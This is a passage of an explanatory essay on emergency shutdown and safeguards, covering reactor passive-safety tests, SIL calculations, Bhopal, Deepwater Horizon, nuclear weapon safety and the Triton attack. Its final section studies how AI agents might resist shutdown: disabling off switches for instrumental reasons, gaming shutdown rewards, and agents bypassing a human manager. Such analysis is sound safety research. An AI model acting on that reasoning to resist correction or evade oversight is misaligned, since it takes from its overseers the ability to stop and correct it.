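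The President's Commission reached a similar conclusion about what would have happened at Three Mile Island if the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel. It calculated a high probability that the building and the rock beneath it would have held in most of the radioactivity, provided cooling continued to remove decay heat for many months. It did not study whether the building's openings for pipes, cables and doors would have survived, or how further operator mistakes might have affected the outcome.

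Improvised cooling can also release radioactive material. Workers at Fukushima poured water through the damaged cores, and some of it leaked or had to be discharged. Nuclear Engineering International reports UN estimates that 3 to 6 PBq of caesium-137 entered the Pacific this way in the first three months, on top of the releases to the air.

### Reactors that settle down by themselves

A plant would be much safer if nobody had to start a pump or open a valve after an accident. Engineers tested this idea on 3 April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, at EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that produced about 60 megawatts of heat. They ran it at full power, disabled the automatic shutdown for the faults they were about to cause, and switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. That afternoon they repeated the experiment but instead cut off the flow that carried heat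 away from the reactor. In both tests the temperature rose, the power fell almost to nothing without any rods moving, and the reactor was undamaged.

As EBR-II heated up, the sodium and the structure of the core expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the reactivity fell. The fuel was a metal that conducts heat well, so it stayed only a little hotter than the sodium around it. This helped because fuel regains some reactivity as it cools, and fuel that starts out cooler regains less. A large pool of sodium, well below its boiling point, absorbed the decay heat.

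The Japan Atomic Energy Agency later ran a similar test on HTTR, a 30-megawatt helium-cooled test reactor with a graphite core. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) describes how staff, with the reactor at full power, stopped all the helium circulators and kept the control rods from going in. Power dropped to nearly zero within 15 minutes. About 14 hours into the test, as the core cooled and the xenon decayed, the chain reaction started again and settled at about 1.2% of full power. The fuel stabilised at around 800°C, far below its limit of 1,600°C.

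So the reactor reached a stable condition without shutting down. Someone would still have to insert the rods or add an absorber, but would have plenty of time. A cooling system outside the reactor vessel also kept running during the test. OECD NEA's *Loss of forced coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* lists a test without that system, but only at 9 megawatts.

### The HTR-PM tests

China has tried the idea at a commercial plant, the HTR-PM in Shandong province. The plant has two helium-cooled reactors, each filled with graphite balls 6 centimetres across. Each ball contains thousands of fuel particles about a millimetre wide, with layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the fission products. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, the researchers consider 1,620°C a proven temperature limit for this fuel.

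Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, dates the tests to 23 August and 1 September 2023, one for each reactor. GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* describes the method. With the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, out of a maximum of 250, the staff cut off all power to the helium blowers and feedwater pumps. They also isolated the steam generators, so the reactor could not lose heat through them. The reactor scrammed, and the decay heat passed through the graphite and the vessel wall to cooling panels outside, which work by natural circulation. Temperatures steadied after about a day and a half, without any emergency cooling.

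These reactors can cool themselves partly because they produce so little heat for their size. The HTR-PM's core generates about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, a thirtieth as much as a pressurised-water reactor's. An hour after shutdown, each cubic metre produces about 34 kilowatts, compared with roughly a megawatt in a pressurised-water reactor. A larger reactor would be harder to cool this way, because decay heat grows with the volume of the core but can escape only through its surface. Dong explains that designers therefore usually limit such reactors to around 200 megawatts and combine several to make a large plant. The electricity costs about 20% more than from a pressurised-water plant, although the researchers hope mass production will close the gap.

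Dong calls the results the first confirmation that inherently safe reactors exist at commercial scale. GRS objects to the wording and cites IAEA advice from the early 1990s against calling a whole reactor inherently safe. A reactor can have inherent protection against one kind of accident and still be vulnerable to another.

The tests left out several kinds of accident. The control rods went in, so the Chinese engineers showed that decay heat could be removed but not, as the Japanese test did, that the reactor could control its own power. They also kept the helium under control and the system intact. GRS is mainly concerned about accidents in which air or water gets into the core. Air can react with hot graphite and do considerable damage, though a large early inflow would probably require two leaks at once, so that air could flow through the core as it does up a chimney. Water in the steam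 generator is at higher pressure than the helium in the reactor, so a broken tube could let it in. The water would then raise the reactivity, corrode the graphite and possibly force open the safety valves. To limit this, the designers put the steam generator lower than the core and made it possible to isolate it.

The EBR-II results are also hard to extend to large plants. In a bigger sodium-cooled core, neutrons have farther to travel before they escape, so expansion may lower reactivity less, and boiling sodium can increase it. Neither EBR-II test involved a sodium fire or a control rod suddenly coming out.

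### Doing without a containment building

The HTR-PM does not have a pressure-tight containment building. It relies mainly on its coated fuel particles to hold in radioactive material, an approach called "functional containment" that has caused controversy in the United States. According to GRS, if a pipe breaks, the first rush of helium carries little radioactive material because the particles still hold nearly all of it, so the plant can release the gas through filters. Anything that escapes from the fuel later will then have little pressure behind it and be easier to filter. A sealed building would trap the early helium, and the resulting pressure could push later releases out through a crack.

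The particles also limit the damage from a single failure. Each reactor contains roughly five billion of them, and one with a faulty coating releases only its own contents, whereas one large hole in a containment building can make the whole containment fail.

Because the fuel is also the containment, whatever damages one damages the other. A bad batch of coatings, unexpectedly high temperatures or air in the core could affect millions of particles at once. Multiplying the small failure rates of individual particles would then greatly underestimate the chance of many failing together, as it does for redundant shutdown channels. A separate containment building protects by different physical means and doesn't depend on how well the factory made the fuel.

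Three Mile Island also supports the case for a containment building. The building there withstood the unexpectedly early hydrogen burn, in an accident that began with a leak much smaller than the ones the NRC had concentrated on. Specialised safeguards are less likely to protect against unforeseen events, because their designers have to know what could go wrong. Supporters of functional containment can fairly reply that hydrogen from overheated metal cladding, like high-pressure steam, is a problem of water-cooled reactors.

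Both arguments depend on how well engineers understand the new reactor's possible accidents. For helium-cooled reactors, the evidence is now good on loss of cooling but weaker on air and water entering a full-scale reactor. Until the weaker evidence improves, there is a reasonable case for requiring a conventional containment building on at least the first few reactors, even though some of them probably won't need it.

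## 1974–2026: emergency shutdown in other hazardous industries

Chemical plants and oil refineries rarely have anything like a reactor's containment building, so they depend more than reactors do on stopping a process before something escapes. On 1 June 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Over the following decades, some engineers worked to make shutdown systems more reliable, while others argued that plants should hold smaller amounts of dangerous material.

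### Safety integrity levels

Work on shutdown systems led to two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to industries such as chemicals, oil and gas. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2003 text of IEC 61511 unchanged as *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009).

The standard calls a plant's automatic shutdown equipment a safety instrumented system. It includes everything from the sensor that detects trouble to the valve that closes. Unless the ordinary control system meets the same standard, it must be separate enough from the shutdown equipment that a control fault cannot compromise the shutdown. The plant must normally also have a manual stop button that works without the safety system's computer. After a shutdown, the process normally stays stopped until someone resets it.

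Each shutdown function gets a safety integrity level, or SIL, based on its average failure probability on demand.

| Level | Failure probability on demand | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

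The Canadian limit for a CANDU shutdown system, 1 failure in 1,000 demands, is on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Level 4 is rare in the process industries, and the standard advises against relying on it because that performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

The probability of failure depends heavily on how often staff test the valve. If hidden faults develop at a rate of *λ* per year and tests take place every *T* years, a fault will on average go undetected for half the interval between tests. The valve's average failure probability is therefore about *λT*/2. A valve that sticks once in 50 years has a failure probability of 1 in 100 with yearly tests, but 1 in 20 with a test every five years. This formula covers only random hardware faults. According to the standard, engineers can assess many other causes, such as design mistakes, only qualitatively.

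A shutdown can also be dangerous itself. Designers have to look for states that are safe separately but not together. For example, if several units release gas to the same flare at once, the flare may not be able to burn it all.

### A worked example

Engineers choose the level by working out how much protection the other safeguards provide, a method called layers-of-protection analysis. Suppose a control system regulates the cooling of a chemical reactor. If it fails, the reaction runs away and the vessel bursts. Under the standard, engineers must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, which is 0.088 failures a year, or about one every 11 years.

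The remaining figures are illustrative. The company wants at most one burst vessel in a million years. It has an alarm that prompts an operator to act, which fails 1 time in 10, and a pressure relief valve, which fails 1 time in 100. If both count, the vessel would burst 0.088 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000088 times a year, or 88 times the target, so the plant needs a SIL 1 shutdown function.

| Safeguards that count | Bursts per year without a shutdown function | Further reduction needed | Level |
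|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and relief valve | 0.000088 | 88 times | SIL 1 |
| Relief valve only | 0.00088 | 880 times | SIL 2 |
| Alarm only | 0.0088 | 8,800 times | SIL 3 |
| Neither | 0.088 | 88,000 times | SIL 4 |

The alarm does not count as a safeguard if it runs on the control system whose failure started the accident. The relief valve may not count either if process residue can block it, because the same residue may block the shutdown system's sensors. The standard specifically mentions this kind of common-cause failure. The required level can therefore range from the easiest to one that the standard advises against, depending on what the safeguards share.

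### Removing the hazard

If the calculation gives SIL 4, the standard recommends considering a change to the process itself or adding other layers. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, thought designers should consider changing the process first. He summed up his argument in the title of a 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak". The Flixborough plant held so much cyclohexane because only a small part of it reacted on each pass and the rest was recirculated. A more efficient reaction would have needed less of it.

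Kletz's approach, called inherent safety, also includes using a less dangerous chemical, running the process at lower temperature or pressure, and simplifying equipment so that people make fewer mistakes. Once a hazard is removed, the plant doesn't need a sensor or a weekly test for it, and there is no safeguard that someone could bypass to keep production going.

The main difficulty is that the hazard may reappear somewhere else. For example, a plant with a smaller storage tank may need more deliveries by road. In the introduction to the current edition of IEC 61511, the IEC (2017) agrees that an inherently safe process is usually best, but adds that this is sometimes impossible or impractical.

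### Bhopal: safeguards that were out of service

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid, reacted violently in a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Gas escaped over the surrounding shanty towns. Officials first estimated that 1,700 people had died. Unofficial estimates were higher, and later official counts rose to several thousand.

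The plant's refrigeration was supposed to keep the liquid cold and slow any reaction, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare tower to burn it. But the refrigeration was not working, and the flare was disconnected for repairs. A paper from India's medical research council, ICMR, lists the lack of refrigeration and malfunctioning neutralisation equipment among the possible causes, along with the long storage of 42 tons of the chemical. The scrubber and flare were designed for much smaller releases, so they probably could not have coped with this one even in working order.

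*Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), the Indian government's scientific investigation, blamed poor design and insufficient precautions, according to a news report republished by Sikh Heritage Education. The investigation rejected sabotage, which Union Carbide later argued was the cause. This dispute is about how water got into the tank and has little bearing on the safeguards, which should have limited the release whoever was responsible.

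A layers-of-protection analysis that treated these safeguards as independent would have been badly misleading. Although the equipment was physically diverse, neglect could disable all of it, because the same managers were responsible for every safeguard at a plant that was losing money and had stopped producing the chemical weeks earlier.

Bhopal also became the standard example for Kletz's argument. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, which the plant made only to turn into something else. Keeping a large stock of it was convenient but not essential.

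### Deepwater Horizon: a last resort that could not cut the pipe

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and clamps for closing the well, sat on the sea floor nearly a mile below the rig. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, which the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares to massive metal scissors. The ram's two blades were supposed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

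Investigators agree that the pipe was off-centre, so the blades could not cut it properly. Forensic engineers working for the federal investigation reached that conclusion within a year of the blowout (Dittrick, *DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP released*, 2011). Investigators disagree about when and why the pipe moved. Earlier investigations assumed that it had buckled days after the blowout began. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014), it probably buckled within minutes, and the shear ram closed that same night.

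In the Board's account, the crew first closed another set of rams, which sealed the space around the pipe and briefly stopped the flow. The resulting large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe bent it. The shear ram then punctured the pipe instead of cutting it cleanly, and much more oil and gas escaped. If this is right, one safeguard disabled the next by working as intended. The Board had the full test data, which earlier investigators did not, so its account is probably the better one, but it still depends on calculations about a pipe that nobody could see.

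The controls were also in poor condition. Two identical units, the blue and yellow pods, could each trigger the shear ram. A wiring error had disabled the blue pod by draining a battery. The yellow pod had a different wiring error and a different battery failure, which happened to cancel each other out. The faults were there before the preventer reached the well, but the companies had regularly tested only the parts needed for everyday drilling, not the emergency systems.

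Better testing would have found the wiring errors and dead batteries, but might not have revealed the buckling, because the industry did not know that a pipe could bend this way. The Board also found that the ram could not reliably cut the thicker pipe used for most of the drilling, even if the pipe was perfectly centred. A test would have shown this only if it used the thicker pipe.

### Nuclear weapons: strong links and weak links

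Designers of nuclear weapons face almost the opposite problem. A weapon is safe when nothing happens, so its safeguards have to prevent an action rather than trigger one.

The earliest American nuclear bombs had strong inherent safety because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. A crash could set off the ordinary explosives but not a nuclear detonation. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety. The military gave up this separation in the late 1950s because it wanted weapons ready for immediate use, and had to rely on switches instead.

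On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a single low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. On other flights, short circuits or human errors had left such switches in the armed position.

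In 1968 the Pentagon required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. The safety record could not show that weapons met limits this low. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a nuclear detonation per accident was below about 9%. Many were much weaker tests because the nuclear material was not in the bomb.

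Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for these safety devices, also found that some of their assumptions about accidents were wrong. They had expected solder to melt in a fire and break the circuits, but experiments showed that burned circuit boards could create new connections. The engineers decided to design parts that would fail predictably instead of relying on how ordinary parts happened to fail.

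Nuclear weapon designers put the components needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. The only way through is a mechanical switch called a strong link, which opens only after it receives a "unique signal", a pattern that often has 24 steps. If each step were a random choice between two possibilities, the right pattern would come up about once in 17 million (2²⁴) attempts. Stray electricity is not random in this way, so engineers also check that the pattern does not resemble signals an accident could produce. A typical strong link locks after a wrong step. The weapon does not store the pattern, so a short circuit cannot release it.

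No barrier can survive every fire, so the weapon also needs a weak link, a part that is essential for detonation but fails at a lower temperature than the barrier and strong links. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In a fuel fire, it should melt first and leave the weapon permanently inoperable.

This depends on the weak link getting hot in time. Plummer and Greenwood note that in first-generation designs the weak link, a capacitor, was not always next to the strong link, so a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link first. Later designs placed the two closer together or combined them.

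A weapon usually has two strong links in series, of different types and with different patterns. Like the reliability of reactor shutdown systems, the one-in-a-million figure depends on the safeguards being independent. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design gets more complex. Simulations and tests of parts support the figure, which is much more convincing than the older estimates because it does not depend on predicting exactly what will happen in a crash.

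Safety improvements were slow to reach the stockpile. In the 1950s the Army had objected to an extra switch on missile warheads because it might stop them working in a war, much as a plant manager might object to a safeguard that causes spurious trips. By 1990 only half of the weapons had the new safety design. The design protects only against accidents. A strong link responds to the correct signal whether or not the sender has permission to send it, so other controls have to prevent unauthorized use.

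### The 2017 attack on a safety system

The failure probabilities in IEC 61511 cover faults and mistakes, but someone can also disable a shutdown system on purpose. In 2017 hackers installed malware on the safety controllers of a refinery outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Hart Energy identifies the refinery as Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. A U.S. indictment accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part, but no court has tried the case.

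Prosecutors say that the software, known as Triton, was meant to let the plant run in a dangerous state while everything looked normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut down the plant twice. Engineers in the control room noticed nothing wrong before part of the complex stopped on the evening of 4 August, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*.

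The fail-safe design worked, since a fault in the controllers stopped the process. But it helped only because the attackers made a mistake. If their software had disabled the protection without causing a fault, the plant would have kept running, and perhaps nobody would have known until an emergency.

Calculations that treat safeguards as independent are also unreliable when someone attacks the system. Random faults rarely disable two safeguards in the same week, but an intruder can look for a way to disable both and choose when to do it. A SIL 3 rating is therefore no evidence that a system can withstand an attack.

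The IEC began to deal with this a year before the attack. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) describes two new requirements. Companies must assess the security of the safety system and every device connected to it, and design the system to withstand the risks they find. The assessment must cover threats, weaknesses, possible consequences and likelihood. No database records how often attacks happen, so companies use rough rankings of likelihood instead of rates like those for valve failures.

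The IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as part of its set of standards. In November 2024 the process-industry association NAMUR extended its more detailed security-risk assessment method to plants where safety and ordinary control share a controller or programming computer (*NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised*, 2024). Sharing saves money, but it lets an intruder reach both systems from one computer.

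A third edition of the general standard, IEC 61508, is nearly finished. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). A draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but leaves most of the detailed protection to separate security standards. The draft also covers some kinds of AI software, with extra requirements for those that are harder to verify. For the class hardest to verify, integrity levels can apply to the hardware but not to the AI software.

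### Do more safeguards make accidents less likely?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads too quickly for people to work out what is happening. He developed the idea after studying Three Mile Island. Extra safeguards in such systems add parts, connections and misleading signals, and may encourage people to take more risks. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because better management could not make them safe enough.

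A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict his argument. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants were complex and fast-moving but had surprisingly few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, having several people check the same thing, and letting whoever knew most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting that the deck is not clear. Giving junior staff this authority removes some of the reluctance to shut down that was dangerous elsewhere.

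Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had been no accidental detonation or war. If the theory was wrong, Sagan should have found careful organisations that caught problems early and learned from them. Instead, he found many close calls, which military organisations often played down.

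During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan's most telling example is the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four nuclear bombs on board. It had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken link. If the bomber had hit the radar, or a bomb had detonated, the accident could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, and a backup meant to prevent false alarms could have caused one.

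Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. But none of these incidents led to a nuclear detonation, and a defender of the Berkeley group could say that people and safeguards caught the errors in time. La Porte also objected that his group had studied how some organisations perform so well, and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The disagreement is hard to settle with historical cases, because a near miss can count as evidence of either danger or resilience.

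Perrow's argument also conflicts with the usual advice to protect complex technology with many layers of defence. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, use Goldsboro to argue that developers of advanced AI need such layers because complex systems can fail in so many ways. Perrow expects the layers themselves to cause trouble because of that complexity.

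His argument is most persuasive for safeguards that can act on the system or mislead the people running it, such as the Thule bomber and the rams that bent the Macondo drill pipe. It is weaker for a part like the capacitor that melts in a fire, which adds almost no new interactions. If the capacitor fails at the wrong time, the weapon just does not work. Designers can therefore ask what harm each new safeguard could do by acting when it should not, as well as how often it might fail to act.

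## 1951–2026: why an AI system might resist being switched off

A control rod can fail to enter the core because it jams, but an AI system that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can usually achieve more while it is on. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that such a system differs from ordinary machinery because it can model its own stop mechanism and defeat it. The nearest industrial parallel is the 2017 refinery attack, in which intruders deliberately targeted the safety controllers, though with AI the attack would come from the process that the safeguard is supposed to stop.

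*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry back to a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing. Turing thought machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep them subservient. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that they gave it the purpose they really wanted. His warning, like Turing's, did not depend on the machine defending itself.

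In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. Self-preservation is then an instrumental goal, a means to something else, and the system doesn't need a survival instinct to have it.

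A robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a robot has a 95% chance of bringing the coffee if it stays on, and that there is a 20% chance someone will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Disabling the switch first would raise that to 90%, allowing for the lost time.

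But the argument assumes that the robot chooses its actions by their effect on a future goal, knows that people can switch it off, and can do something about it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the game-playing program MuZero as an example of a system that lacks this knowledge and ability, so it makes no difference what MuZero wants. The argument also assumes that nothing in the robot's goals outweighs the benefit of tampering with the switch. A robot that gave enough weight to its owner's wishes would leave the switch alone. Words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand here, since the argument applies to any system that meets these conditions and acts as if it had preferences.

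### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated the problem mathematically in *Corrigibility*. They called a system corrigible if it lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any new system it builds is corrigible too.

They then studied a much simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It tries to maximise a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button and otherwise do its ordinary job. It should have no reason to prevent a press or to cause one, and any successors it builds should obey the button too.

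An obvious design gives the agent points for shutting down when its off button is pressed, but the right number of points is hard to choose. Suppose the ordinary task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance of a press. By giving up 1 point of the task, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If shutting down earns less than 7.75 points, the agent does best by making a press less likely. If it earns more than 10.25, the agent does best by provoking one, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent leaves the button alone only between those values. If tampering takes only 0.1 points off the task, that range shrinks to about 9.78 to 10.03. The reward therefore has to match the value of the task almost exactly, and that value keeps changing as the agent works.

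Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way to keep the two equal. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. A clever AI would simply try to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to whether they went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's score after a press is

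shutdown score + (expected task score without a press − expected shutdown score after a press)

The term in brackets adds the score the agent would have expected from continuing its work and subtracts the score it expected from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any of its task to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after a press because the term in brackets is fixed by then, and only the shutdown score depends on what the agent does next.

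An indifferent agent behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but if this takes any effort, it won't. Such a stop also needs regular testing, as CANDU's shutoff rods do, and the agent would put no effort into that.

An agent that is compensated for being shut down may also press its own shutdown button after bad luck. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which raises the expected score without a press to 10. Because the compensation matches that score, the agent gets 10 points on tails as well.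 An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button.

The authors thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem, but saw no easy fix for the neglected machinery. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a job. Stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while taking down a half-finished building might require parts of the agent to run for days. No single shutdown state is safe in every situation, just as no single position was for the cooling valves at Fukushima.

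### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut down the robot and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it carried in the boxes. Plant operators face similar pressure to avoid shutdowns when spurious trips are costly.

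As a remedy, Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own choices instead of an event in its surroundings. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again.

Whether this works depends on how the learning rule values an action. Q-learning calculates the value as if the best available action will come next, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. Sarsa uses whichever action actually came next, including forced ones. In the warehouse, Q-learning's estimate for the trip outside would stay at about 1, while Sarsa's would fall towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having it use the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

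Their proofs for these two rules require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, and enough freedom to keep exploring. Interruptions therefore cannot be certain from the start, though their probability can rise towards 1. The authors proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but such an agent is impossible to build. They left open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly without first estimating what each action is worth. Developers mostly use policy search methods to train language models by reinforcement learning, so these proofs offer little assurance about today's chatbots and agents.

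Ignoring interruptions is not always desirable. If people switch off a robot at two o'clock every morning, it should put down what it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled stops might need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

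Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for the human to decide, and the human always decides correctly, it acts only when the action is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains by leaving the off switch working because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

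People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that rate the robot does better by bypassing the human.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. For a robot that leans towards acting, waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the human must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

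| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain of its judgement gains nothing by letting even a perfect human switch it off, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Sometimes people would want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But an overconfident robot follows the same reasoning, and it would resist in just the cases where people most need to stop it. In the game, the switch therefore depends on the robot's judgement of its own reliability. If that judgement is wrong for the same reason as its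 judgement of the action, reactor engineers would call it a common-cause failure.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. In the simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which a robot is uncertain enough to accept being switched off but certain enough to be useful.

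The model also assumes that the robot can learn what people want only by watching the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection a year earlier. A system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure how to do it, would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty stops a system from disabling the switch only if the system treats a press as evidence about what it should be trying to do, and the programmers have to get that right in advance.

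### When two deferential agents stop deferring

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that agents which would each defer to a human alone may stop deferring when they work together. They assume a human who errs more often when the options are close in value. The size of the errors depends on a number *β*. At *β* = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time. If an agent's estimate of an action's value has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a single agent defers when

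|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign and one manager can stop either. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's is worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. For *β* = 1 the limit is 0.5, so each agent would defer if it were alone, though only just. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first. (Scrapping its own campaign is never an agent's best choice here.)

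| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whether or not agent 2 launches. Knowing this, agent 2 also launches, because it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do harm. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, although each expects a better result if both wait.

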